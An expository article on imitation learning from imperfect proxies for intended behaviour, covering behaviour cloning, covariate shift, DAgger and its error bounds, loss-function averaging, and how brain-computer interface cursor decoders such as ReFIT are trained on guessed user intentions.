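# Learning a policy from an imperfect proxy for the intended behaviour

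## What does it mean to learn from a stand-in for what someone wants?

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by having it copy an expert. The expert is often a person, but it can also be a planning program, a hand-written rule or another trained model. Engineers use imitation learning for robots, cars, language models and medical devices, usually because producing examples of good behaviour is easier than programming it. But the expert's actions rarely match exactly what people want from the machine, and only those actions enter the training data.

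The difficulty is clearest in brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn recorded brain activity into commands, because nobody can observe what the user wants. In *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues (2025) worked with T15, a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who has lost the use of his arms and legs and whose speech is severely impaired. Surgeons had placed four 64-electrode arrays in a part of his motor cortex usually associated with speech. Every hundredth of a second, a program called a decoder converted 512 numbers describing his neural activity into a velocity for a cursor on a screen. To fit the decoder, the team needed many examples of neural activity paired with the movement T15 intended at that instant, but they could record only the neural activity.

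So the team guessed what T15 wanted. During calibration, one of nine circles turned green and he tried to move the cursor to it. The team labelled the training data as if he wanted to go straight to the circle at every moment, but they also had to guess how fast he wanted to go. In his first session, they assumed he wanted to go faster the farther the cursor was from the circle. In later sessions, they assumed he wanted a constant speed and left out the moments when the cursor was close to its target. The recordings alone could not show which assumption was closer to the truth.

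Clicks were even harder, because the team did not know exactly when T15 tried to click. On reaching a circle, he might first have tried to stop the cursor. For one analysis, they therefore used the clicks the decoder had already produced as a stand-in for his true intention. That decoder had itself been trained on an earlier stand-in.

During calibration the computer chooses the target, so at least the target is known. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes how T15 later used the cursor on his own computer for writing, web browsing and video calls, where the computer doesn't set the targets. Gontier, Hockeimer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, note that in unsupervised use typically neither the target nor the intent is known. According to Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025),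 in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, the standard workaround is to have the user stop and work through a set sequence of exercises with known targets.

### The terms, and two more cases

A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. T15's decoder is a policy that maps neural activity and the cursor's latest velocity to its next velocity. The *intention* is what the user, or whoever else the system serves, wants done in a given situation. The *expert signal* is the set of actions the learner is trained to copy, which for T15 were arrows pointing from the cursor to the green circle. The *mismatch* is the difference between the expert signal and the intention.

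An *oracle* is an expert signal that can supply an action for any situation, including those the learner has brought about. This definition doesn't require the actions to be correct, so an oracle can be wrong in every situation. Merel, Carlson and colleagues (2015) worked out the correspondence between decoders and policies in *Neuroprosthetic decoder training as imitation learning*, and they use the term more strictly. They call a model of the user's intention an "intention-oracle", but where it differs from the true intention, they regard it as only an attempt at approximating an oracle.

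Driving logs are a similar stand-in for what someone wants. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapts a policy from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Part of the training data consists of 103,000 frames from logs of human driving, and the target for each frame is the path the human went on to take. The intention is presumably something like a safe and comfortable trip along the chosen route, which the log does not contain. If a driver cut a corner, training treats the cut corner as correct. The training also copies a second expert, the original openpilot model, whose plan is the target for some frames. This is meant to keep the adapted network close to the original.

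For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Supervised fine-tuning, a common step in turning a raw text predictor into an assistant, uses answers written by people or a stronger model as the expert signal. Someone who asks a question wants a true and useful answer, but the training data contain one writer's answer, including its gaps and the writer's habits. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms situation, action and expert to agents, which are language models that work through a task in many turns with software tools. For an agent, the situation is the entire history of the task so far, the action is one turn (any reasoning plus the command it issues), and the expert is a larger model, called the teacher.

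### Behaviour cloning and drift

The simplest form of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*. Somebody records the expert at work, a program splits the recording into pairs of situation and action, and ordinary supervised learning fits a policy to the pairs. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, treats this as a minimisation over the policy's adjustable parameters $\theta$, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

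$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, \pi_\theta(s_j)\big)$$

Here $s_j$ is a recorded situation, $a_j$ is the action the expert took in it, and $M$ is the number of pairs. The loss $\ell$ grows as the policy's output gets further from the expert's action. For a velocity or a steering angle, a common choice is the squared distance between the two. For a choice among discrete options, such as the next word, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's choice. The expression has no term for the intention. According to Santana, behaviour cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally.

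It also has a weakness that would remain even if the expert were perfect. The recorded pairs cover only situations the expert reached, but once the learner acts by itself, its own actions determine which situations it faces. Suppose a cloned driving policy steers a fraction of a degree too far to the left. A second later, the car is slightly left of where any recorded driver would have been. The policy now has to extrapolate from examples that don't quite fit, so its next error is likely to be larger, which takes the car somewhere the examples fit even less well. A very good driver makes this problem worse, because someone who never strays from the lane never demonstrates how to get back into it.

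Such a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use is called *covariate shift*. Most statistical learning methods assume that both come from the same distribution. In imitation learning, the learner's own predictions break this assumption because they influence what it observes afterwards, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

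This makes the usual check on a trained model unreliable. A policy can predict the expert's actions very well on recordings held back from training and still leave the road after a minute. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), which studies a policy in a driving simulator, therefore treats a low error on such recordings as necessary but not sufficient for good driving. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a similar example of a robot whose slightly misaligned grasp leads to observations that no demonstration covered. A software agent might edit the wrong file early on and then be working in a codebase that the teacher would never have produced.

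### DAgger

If the data lack the situations that the learner gets into, one can collect data from those situations. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It usually starts from a policy cloned from the expert's recordings and then repeats four steps.

1. The current policy acts, and the system stores every situation it reaches, bad ones included.
2. The oracle states, for each stored situation, which action it would take there.
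3. The new pairs of situation and oracle action join all the pairs from earlier rounds.
4. Supervised learning fits a new policy to the whole collection.

The dataset pairs the situations the learner reaches with the actions the oracle would take in them. When the learner takes a wrong turn, the dataset therefore records how the oracle would recover, not the learner's mistaken action. After a set number of rounds, the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation.

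Early policies can be so poor that they wander into places no later policy would visit, and labels for those places are of little use. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert share control while the data come in. In round $i$ the acting policy is

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat{\pi}_i$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat{\pi}_i$ is the learner's current policy and $\beta_i$ is the expert's share, which typically starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0. In the original algorithm the formula describes a lottery: at each step the expert's action takes effect with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the learner's does.

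Designers of brain-computer interfaces tend to blend the two actions instead. At the start of T15's calibration, the computer alone moved the cursor to the target while the decoder made predictions in the background. Once those predictions were good enough, the cursor followed a weighted sum of the decoder's predicted velocity and a vector pointing straight at the target. By the end, the decoder alone moved the cursor. Every two to three seconds, the program refitted the decoder to the data gathered so far. This loop is nearly the same as DAgger's, and Merel and colleagues show that several earlier methods of training decoders fit the same template.

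The loop needs an oracle, and some oracles take far more work to consult than others. The straight-to-target rule needs only a line of arithmetic to find the direction from the cursor to the circle, wherever the cursor has ended up. A teacher model can respond to any history, but it has to be run each time. A human driver would have to say what he would have done in thousands of situations he was never in. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), which is about predicting road users' paths, identifies this manual labelling as the factor that limits DAgger's scalability. It instead lets the model drift and then trains the drifted predictions against the original log. *Lao Siji* does something similar with 70,000 frames seen from a shifted viewpoint, up to a metre to the side or a few degrees off in heading, and keeps the logged path as the target.

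Both methods use another guess in place of the oracle. The log records what a driver did from his actual position in the lane. Nobody asked him whether he would have aimed for the same path from a metre to the left, or returned to it more gently.

### Failing to copy, and copying something wrong

DAgger brings a learner closer to its expert. Whether that also brings it closer to what anyone wanted is a separate matter. Where an action is a number or an arrow, simple arithmetic separates the two. Let $\hat{\pi}(s)$ be the learner's action in situation $s$, $\pi^*(s)$ the expert's action and $w(s)$ the action that the user wants. Then

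$$\hat{\pi}(s) - w(s) = \big[\hat{\pi}(s) - \pi^*(s)\big] + \big[\pi^*(s) - w(s)\big]$$

The first bracket is the copying error and the second is the mismatch. With an oracle at hand, an engineer can compute the copying error in any situation. The mismatch contains $w(s)$, which nobody recorded. (The usual notation does not help here. In neighbouring fields an asterisk marks the optimal policy, and in imitation learning it often marks whichever expert happened to be available.)

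*Physical AI* distinguishes drift from two other problems, a poor fit to the demonstrated actions and the averaging of distinct strategies. Averaging occurs when, for example, some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left, others pass it on the right, and the learner heads for the middle. All three problems are entirely part of the copying error. More data, a better network or a few rounds of DAgger may reduce them, but these remedies don't change the mismatch between the proxy and the intended behaviour. The guarantees that Ross and colleagues prove for DAgger are also relative to the expert.

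The two errors can look the same, since the cursor misses the circle in both cases. Comparing the decoder's output with its labels helps tell them apart. If the output is far from the labels, the decoder has failed to copy them. If the output is close to the labels but the cursor still goes where T15 did not want it, the labels are suspect.

Flawed demonstrations are a different problem from covariate shift, though textbooks sometimes conflate them. A policy cloned from a hesitant driver will hesitate even on roads the driver took every day, where there is no drift, and asking the same driver for more labels will produce more hesitation. Santana lists overshot turns, hesitation and jerky movements by human demonstrators among the sources of covariate shift, alongside small networks and noisy sensors, but he also notes that even perfect imitation of flawed demonstrations can lead to worse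 performance. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write in their survey, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, that an imitation learner's main aim is to replicate the expert, and that a suboptimal expert may pass on bias or errors.

Different kinds of mismatch between the proxy and the intended behaviour affect the learned policy differently. For decoders, Merel and colleagues distinguish fixed transformations, random noise and errors that vary with the situation. The other two kinds are delay and unequal information.

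- A *constant bias* alters every action in the same way, as when the labels always point ten degrees to the left of where the user wants to go.
- A *bias that depends on the situation* is worse in some places than in others: the straight-to-target rule may serve well in the middle of the screen and badly beside the circle, where the user is trying to brake.
- *Noise* scatters the expert's actions around the intended ones with no preferred direction.
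- *Delay* puts signal and intention out of step: in T15's calibration each new circle turned green the moment the previous trial ended, so an arrow to it was already out of step with a man who had yet to notice the change.
- *Different information* means that the expert acts on something the learner will not have; the rule behind T15's labels uses the position of the green circle, whereas the decoder receives only his neural activity and the cursor's own motion, so that even an expert who does exactly what the user wants may be impossible to copy.

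## What does a learner optimise when it is trained to copy an expert signal?

Behaviour cloning and DAgger collect their data differently, but both use supervised learning on pairs of situations and expert actions. If the expert always takes the same action for a given learner observation, a good learner reproduces that action. But the expert often acts differently in situations that the learner cannot tell apart. The learner then has to respond to all of them in the same way, and the loss function determines that response.

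### Averaging

Suppose the expert has heard on the radio which lane of a road is closed, so at one spot he steers 30 degrees left in 60% of cases and 30 degrees right in the other 40%. The learner has only a camera, and the picture is the same every time.

If the learner outputs an angle $u$, with left as positive, its average squared error is $0.6(u-30)^2 + 0.4(u+30)^2$. Always steering 30 degrees left gives an error of 1,440, because the learner is then 60 degrees out in 40% of cases. Driving straight on gives 900. The error is lowest, at 864, when the learner steers 6 degrees left. This is the average of the expert's angles ($0.6 \times 30 - 0.4 \times 30$), although the expert never chooses it.

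The same thing happens in general. Let $a$ be the expert's action, $o$ what the learner observes, and $m(o)$ the average expert action over all the cases in which the learner observes $o$. For any output $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|a-u\|^2 \mid o\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\|a-m(o)\|^2 \mid o\big] + \|m(o)-u\|^2$$

The cross term drops out because deviations from an average sum to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on $u$, and the second is zero when $u = m(o)$, so the best output is the average expert action. The first term is therefore the minimum loss (864 in the example), which more data cannot lower.

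Averaging arrows instead of angles affects speed as well as direction. Take two equally long arrows, one pointing 30 degrees left of straight ahead and the other 30 degrees right, with the same 60:40 weights. Their average points 6.6 degrees left and is 13% shorter than either. If the neural activity does not distinguish between two directions, a cursor decoder will therefore move the cursor in a compromise direction and more slowly than its labels specify.

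Under log loss the learner outputs a probability for each action. If $p(a \mid o)$ is how often the expert takes action $a$ when the learner observes $o$, and $q(a \mid o)$ is the learner's probability, the average loss is

$$-\sum_a p(a\mid o)\,\log q(a\mid o) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the expert is to the learner, and the learner cannot change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $q = p$. So the best learner reproduces the expert's frequencies, steering left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4.

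Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove this under the name "policy averaging". They write $f(s)$ for the part of the full situation $s$ that the learner can observe, and show that the best imitator's action probabilities at an observation $o$ are the teacher's probabilities averaged over all situations with $f(s) = o$, weighted by how often each occurs in the training data. The result requires the set of available policies to include every rule based on $f(s)$ alone. In DAgger, if the learner's own driving brings it to the closed lane more often on days when the expert goes right, the 60:40 mixture and the best output both change, even though the expert behaves exactly as before.

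Sampling from the learned probabilities at least produces actions that the expert sometimes takes. But the learner's random choice is independent of what the expert hears on the radio, so learner and expert agree in only 52% of cases ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). Taking the most probable action, which here means always steering left, would raise agreement to 60%. None of these rules recovers the reason for the expert's choice, and Weihs and colleagues construct tasks in which averaging ruins performance.

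### Distance from the intention

The learner's departure from the intention $w(s)$ is the sum of the copying error and the mismatch. For the sizes of these errors, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|\hat{\pi}(s)-w(s)\| \;\le\; \|\hat{\pi}(s)-\pi^*(s)\| + \|\pi^*(s)-w(s)\|$$

and the same holds for averages over any collection of situations. The first term on the right is the size of the copying error, or *imitation error*. If the labels point 10 degrees to the left of where the user wants to go, and the decoder stays within 2 degrees of the labels, then the decoder is between 8 and 12 degrees wrong. Better training narrows that range towards 10, not towards 0.

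A learner that copies the labels badly can do what the user wants by chance. If the labels point 10 degrees too far left, a learner that errs 10 degrees to the right of them points exactly where the user wants. Further training would then lower the training loss but make the learner worse for the user.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) divides the gap between expert and learner into three parts. Optimisation error arises when the search misses the best available policy, finite-sample error comes from having too few demonstrations, and misspecification error arises when no available policy matches the expert. More demonstrations reduce only the finite-sample error. The paper measures success by the expert's performance, so its three parts do not include the mismatch between the expert signal and the intended behaviour.

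Under squared error one can say more precisely what a learner inherits from a wrong signal. Imagine two learners with unlimited data and no restriction on their policies. One trains on the expert's actions and the other on the user's true intentions, which in reality nobody has. Each outputs an average, and the difference between their outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi^*(s)-w(s) \mid o\big]$$

This is the mismatch averaged over all the situations that look the same to the learner. Averaging can cancel errors in opposite directions, but it does not reduce an error that always points the same way.

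### How errors add up over a task

So far the learner has faced one situation at a time. Over a whole task, an early error changes the later situations, and Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total error of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the task's length. Let $J$ be the expected total cost of a task of $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert in the situations that the expert reaches. Then

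$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first mistake. The other arises because, after that mistake, the demonstrations may no longer cover the learner's situation, and it may perform as badly as possible at every remaining step.

Errors can build up quickly when each output depends on the last. Imitation can be illustrated by a program that outputs a chain of yes-or-no answers, each based on the previous one, and errs 1% of the time when the previous answer is correct. After a wrong answer, the following ones are also wrong until a second slip happens to correct the chain. By a formula that Ross and colleagues take from Kääriäinen, a chain of 10 answers contains about 0.5 wrong ones on average, and a chain of 100 contains about 29. Ordinary validation would show a 1% error rate for both chains because it always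 supplies the correct previous answer. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends the analysis to demonstrations shaped by hidden factors, some of which only the expert observes, and again obtains a bound that grows with $T^2$.

If the learner makes few errors in the situations that it reaches itself, the bound improves to

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon$$

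where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the learner's own situations. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road the expert needs a second or two to recover, so $u$ is small and the total grows in proportion to $T$. On a cliff path one wrong step may be final. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the quadratic growth is back.

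### What DAgger guarantees

DAgger is a way of getting that low error rate in the learner's own situations. After $N$ rounds, Ross and colleagues prove, at least one of the policies $\hat{\pi}$ produced along the way satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\hat{\pi}}}\big[\ell(s,\hat{\pi})\big] \;\le\; \epsilon_N + \gamma_N + \frac{2\ell_{\max}}{N}\Big[n_\beta + T\!\!\sum_{i=n_\beta+1}^{N}\!\!\beta_i\Big]$$

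The left side is the policy's average loss in the situations that it reaches when it acts alone.

- $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss that the best single available policy would have had on the situations from all $N$ rounds. A camera-only car pays at least this much for not hearing the radio.
- $\gamma_N$ is the average *regret*. In each round the algorithm has to commit to a policy before it receives the next batch of data, and regret is the extra loss compared with the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight.
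- The last term is the price of letting the expert share control, since the data then come partly from situations that the learner alone would not have reached. $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss, $\beta_i$ is the expert's share in round $i$, and $n_\beta$ is the last round in which that share exceeds $1/T$. If the expert acts only in the first round, the whole term is $2\ell_{\max}/N$.

If the loss is bounded and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the expert share shrinks quickly, the last two terms become negligible after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$.

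How fast the average regret falls depends on how the program updates the policy. Merel and colleagues compare three rules for linear decoders with squared error over $K$ cursor reaches. If the program refits the decoder to all the data after each reach, total regret grows only as $\log K$, so the average per reach soon becomes small. If it takes one gradient step on the newest data, total regret grows as $\sqrt{K}$ in general. A moving average over recent fits keeps discarding old data, so its bound is proportional to $K$, which does not guarantee that the average regret approaches zero. This rule may still be sensible if the user's neural activity changes over time or their attention wanders.

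All of these terms are defined relative to the expert signal, and the intention $w$ does not appear in any of them. The loss $\ell$ compares the policy's action with the expert's, $\epsilon_N$ is the best available policy's loss at copying the expert, and the regret is a difference between two such losses.

The bounds on total cost look more promising, because $J$ may be any cost one likes, including the user's real one. But they still start from $J(\pi^*)$. If the expert fails at half its attempts, the theorem promises a learner that fails at not much more than half. (It does not prevent the learner from doing better than the expert. It just gives no reason to expect it.)

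In Ross and colleagues' experiments the expert was good, so the difference between cloning and DAgger came from drift. In one experiment, a person demonstrated how to steer a kart in a racing game where the kart could fall off the track. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. The cloned controller did not improve with more laps, because the expert's good laps were much alike. DAgger's controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In another experiment, on handwriting recognition, the program read each word letter by letter and used its previous guess to help identify the next letter. Cloning recognised 83.6% of letters and DAgger 85.5%. The gain is smaller because the program's own guesses make up only a small part of its input.

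DAgger can also fail to help at all. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) applied it to two tasks, tracking animals' behaviour and tracking their limbs, on which cloned policies scored 0%. The policies still scored 0% afterwards, which the study attributes to the tasks being too difficult for the learner rather than to compounding errors. A policy that never completes a task has therefore not necessarily drifted. The test was fairly small, with 50 practice runs per task and 5,000 further training steps, so a longer one might have given a different result.

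### What later theory changed

The quadratic bound became a standard argument for interactive methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is often too pessimistic. They assume that the available policies include the expert and that training uses log loss. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the cloned policy's shortfall in total reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

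$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of available policies and $n$ is the number of recorded runs. The task length does not appear. If the reward comes once, at the end, a longer task need not be harder to clone. If every step can earn a point, then $R = T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to length, as it does for DAgger in favourable cases.

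The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. The probability that the learner and the expert would disagree at least once during a run is the same whichever of them is acting, because the runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The probability that the learner ever makes a mistake can therefore be estimated from the expert's recordings alone, and the loss after the first mistake is at most $R$.

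This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which starts from a given error rate per step, whereas Foster and colleagues calculate how small the errors become with $n$ complete recordings. The new bound also depends on using the same network at every step, because with a separate policy for each step $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $T$. And if the expert is unpredictable, the number of recordings needed can again grow with $T^2$ in the worst case, even if the learner can query the expert.

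Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theory. The shortfall did not grow with the length of the task for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. It did grow for a program that had to close open brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also required a more complex expert.

One advantage DAgger still has under these assumptions is that it can require less labelling effort. Foster and colleagues count recorded runs. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, instead count individual labelled situations. They prove that interactive labelling takes less total effort if the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss and a label on request does not take too much more effort than a recorded one. On four simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps, their variant of DAgger matched or beat cloning in several cases with half as many labels.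 This comparison favours interaction for a cursor decoder because consulting the straight-to-target rule takes almost no effort.

The other limitation concerns continuous actions. Although a program can output exactly the right word, it will hardly ever output exactly the right steering angle, so the probability of ever disagreeing with the expert is no longer a useful measure. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with task length, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the demonstrations closely will destabilise one of them. In the paper's simulation of such a system, doing nothing ended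 up better than every learned policy.

That system was deliberately built as a worst case. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions but showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues find that demonstrations covering a wide enough range of situations help limit the growth, as do policies that commit to several actions at a time or generate their actions by a more elaborate random process.

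### When no available policy can match the expert

Most of these guarantees assume that the learner could in principle copy the expert exactly. A brain-computer interface decoder cannot because, as Merel and colleagues note, the oracle uses the target, which no decoder has access to. The assumption can also fail when a robot has shorter arms than its demonstrator, or when a small network lacks the capacity to represent a large one.

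Without this assumption, the favourable results for cloning mostly no longer hold. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that even if some available model is close to the expert over whole sequences, training with log loss can select a model whose error is larger by a factor that grows with sequence length. In the worst case, every method that sums a loss over steps has this problem, including online methods. A method that avoids it exists in theory but requires an impractical amount of computation.

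If a learner cannot output $m(o)$ everywhere, the averaging formula implies that training with squared error finds the available policy with the smallest average squared distance from $m(o)$, weighted by how often each observation occurs. This weighting does not account for how much harm each error does. Suppose 99% of the recorded frames show a straight road and 1% show a sharp bend. Being off by 1 degree on the whole straight adds 0.99 to the average loss, and being off by 10 degrees on the bend adds 1.00. A policy that makes only the first error has nearly the same loss as one that makes only the second, although the first policy wobbles slightly and the second leaves the road.

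This is why Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a learner that must make some mistakes has to interact with its environment to find out which ones hurt its performance most. They propose that the learner aim for the best policy it can carry out, which may be very different from the expert's. Their example is a humanoid robot that learns to dunk a basketball from human players. If the robot cannot jump high enough, practice near the rim is wasted, and it would do better to learn a layup.

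One method infers a reward from the demonstrations and lets the learner practise against it, starting from situations the learner can reach by itself. If the set of policies is flexible enough in a particular sense, the unavoidable part of the error provably grows only in proportion to task length. Without some such condition, the amount of practice needed can grow exponentially with task length, even if the learner can query an expert.

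In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze in which the expert's route was blocked. Of the interactive methods compared, only the one that started practice from situations the robot could reach solved the maze. Cloning did poorly throughout. However, the practice situations came from the best policy the robot could carry out, which an engineer would not normally have. A realistic substitute would be recordings of the same robot doing the task imperfectly.

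### Copying the actions without the goal

The training procedure minimises a loss that scores only the actions. This does not imply that the trained system has the expert's goal, or any goal.

In a second game that Ross and colleagues tested, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of its moves to get Mario as far as possible. The learner consisted of four linear classifiers, one for each button, that worked from features of recent screen images. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so no demonstration showed Mario right up against one. As a result, the cloned policy often left Mario standing there, whereas a policy trying to finish the level would have tried jumping.

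DAgger fixed this failure by adding to the training data the planner's button presses for the places where Mario got stuck. After 20 rounds, Mario covered about 3,000 units of stages that average 4,200 to 4,300. The four classifiers still contained no search and no representation of the end of the level.

The easiest way for a large network to predict a purposeful expert accurately might be to compute something like the expert's purpose, but a low imitation loss neither requires this nor rules it out. Even if the network does compute a purpose, the loss doesn't determine which one. For example, recordings of a commuter who drives down the same street to his office every morning fit both "take this street" and "get to the office". A learner could pick up either goal, and the two would lead to different driving only when the street is closed.

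## How much does the choice of expert signal change a brain-controlled cursor?

Engineers can train a cursor decoder by recording a healthy monkey's motor cortex while it moves a cursor with its hand, then pairing the neural activity with the movements. The hand movements are a good expert signal only if the monkey steers a brain-driven cursor the same way it moves its arm. It may well change its strategy, because the cursor has no weight or muscles and often goes the wrong way. A person with paralysis cannot supply hand movements at all.

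The cursor's path under brain control is no better as a label, because it contains the decoder's mistakes, and training on it would teach the next decoder to repeat them. Designers therefore label the neural recording with a guess at the user's intended movement, as T15's team did.

### Three guesses

Let $p$ be the position of the cursor, $g$ the position of the target and $v$ the velocity that the current decoder produced. Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2012), in *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design*, assumed that a monkey wanted to go straight to the target, at whatever speed the cursor happened to have. Once the cursor was on the target, they assumed that the monkey wanted it to stay still:

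$$y_{\text{rotate}} = \begin{cases} \|v\|\,\dfrac{g-p}{\|g-p\|} & \text{off the target}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{on the target}\end{cases}$$

This rotates the decoded velocity until it points at the target and keeps its length.

A simpler guess is the *position-error vector*, the arrow from the cursor to the target:

$$y_{\text{error}} = g-p$$

It points in the same direction but shrinks as the cursor gets closer to the target. Its length is a distance, so someone has to choose a constant to convert it to a speed.

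The third guess comes from control theory. Shanechi, Orsborn and Carmena (2016), in *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling*, treat the user's brain as a controller that watches the cursor and chooses each command $c_t$ to keep a total cost low:

$$J=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\Big(\|p_t-g\|^2+\lambda_v\|v_t\|^2+\lambda_c\|c_t\|^2\Big)$$

The first term penalises distance from the target, the second penalises speed, so that the cursor comes to rest, and the third penalises effort. The sum has no end point because a finite one would require the intended duration of the movement, and an untrained decoder cannot estimate that. If the cursor obeys linear equations of motion, the best command is also linear:

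$$c_t=-L\,(x_t-x^*)$$

Here $x_t$ contains the cursor's position and velocity, $x^*$ is the target position with zero velocity, and $L$ is a matrix that a program computes in advance. The label is the velocity that results from this command.

Shanechi and colleagues tried two versions. The "naturalistic" one assumes that velocity changes gradually, as it did when the monkey moved the cursor by hand, so its label depends partly on the cursor's current velocity. The "instant" one assumes that the command sets the velocity directly, and it drops the separate penalty on speed. For very short time steps, a standard calculation then gives

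$$y_{\text{instant}}=\frac{g-p}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty on effort. This is the position-error vector again, with a constant derived from the cost function. Making effort four times as expensive halves every label.

The rotation rule, the position-error vector and the instant controller all give the same direction and differ only in speed. Suppose the cursor moves at 5 cm per second, and the constant that multiplies distance in the last two is 1 per second. At 8 cm from the target, the rotation rule gives a label of 5 cm per second and the other two give 8. At 2 cm, the rotation rule gives 5 and the others give 2. The rotation rule also keeps any error in the old decoder's speed, which Shanechi and colleagues regard as a weakness while the decoder is still learning.

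### What ReFIT changed

Gilja and colleagues' method, ReFIT, builds on the Kalman filter, a standard way of tracking a moving quantity by combining a prediction from the last estimate with the newest noisy measurement. In the first stage of training, the monkey moves the cursor with its arm, and a program fits an initial decoder to the arm movements. In the second, the monkey controls the cursor through that decoder, and the program rotates the resulting velocities and fits the final decoder to them. This resembles a single round of DAgger, except that the program discards the data from the first stage.

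ReFIT also changed the decoding algorithm. Neural activity varies with the cursor's position as well as with the movement the monkey wants. If some neurons fire more when the cursor is on the right of the screen, a decoder that models only velocity will turn the extra firing into unwanted movement. ReFIT estimates the activity due to position and subtracts it before estimating velocity.

With both changes, two monkeys needed at most half as long to reach a target and hold the cursor there for half a second as they did with an ordinary velocity Kalman filter. By this measure, their performance was 75–85% of what they achieved with their arms. With the ordinary filter, the cursor took only modestly longer to first reach the target, but it often overshot and had to come back. On a task with targets anywhere on the screen, one monkey used ReFIT for over 90 minutes and succeeded on more than 98%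 of trials. With the ordinary filter, the success rate was below 40%, and the monkeys would not continue for more than half an hour.

The labels probably account for a large part of ReFIT's advantage. *Intention estimation in brain-machine interfaces* tested them separately and found that they raised the rate at which two monkeys acquired targets by 37% and 59%. Halving the time per target would roughly double that rate, ignoring pauses and holding times, but the experiments differ too much to calculate the labels' exact share. Gilja and colleagues also report that setting the velocity label to zero while the cursor was on the target improved control without any change to the algorithm.

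The second stage of training seems to have mattered less. Once the labels reflected the estimated intention, one-stage and two-stage training performed about equally well. Perhaps drift does little harm here because the cursor can easily recover from almost any position on the screen.

Gilja and colleagues showed that the method does not require arm movements either. With both arms restrained, the monkeys watched a recording of a moving cursor, and the program fitted the initial decoder to that recording. In six later sessions, the monkeys acquired 94–98% of targets, in under 0.9 seconds on average.

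A decoder trained entirely on straight-line labels can still handle curves. When Gilja and colleagues had a monkey steer around barriers, it succeeded on 75% of trials with ReFIT and 77% with its arm. Shanechi and colleagues moved the target half a second into some movements, and their monkey still acquired 88% of those targets, compared with 92% when the target stayed put. The decoder learns only which neural activity goes with which direction, so the assumption of a straight path only has to be roughly right during training.

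### An oracle for an arm

Merel and colleagues interpret the rotated velocities as an improvised oracle. They separate five choices that ReFIT had combined: the device being controlled, the task's objective, the oracle, the type of decoder and the rule for updating it. Engineers can then replace the oracle without changing the rest of the training loop. The oracle is a function $\pi^*(x,n,g)$ and the decoder is a function $\pi(x,n)$, where $x$ is the state of the device, $n$ is the neural activity and $g$ is the goal.

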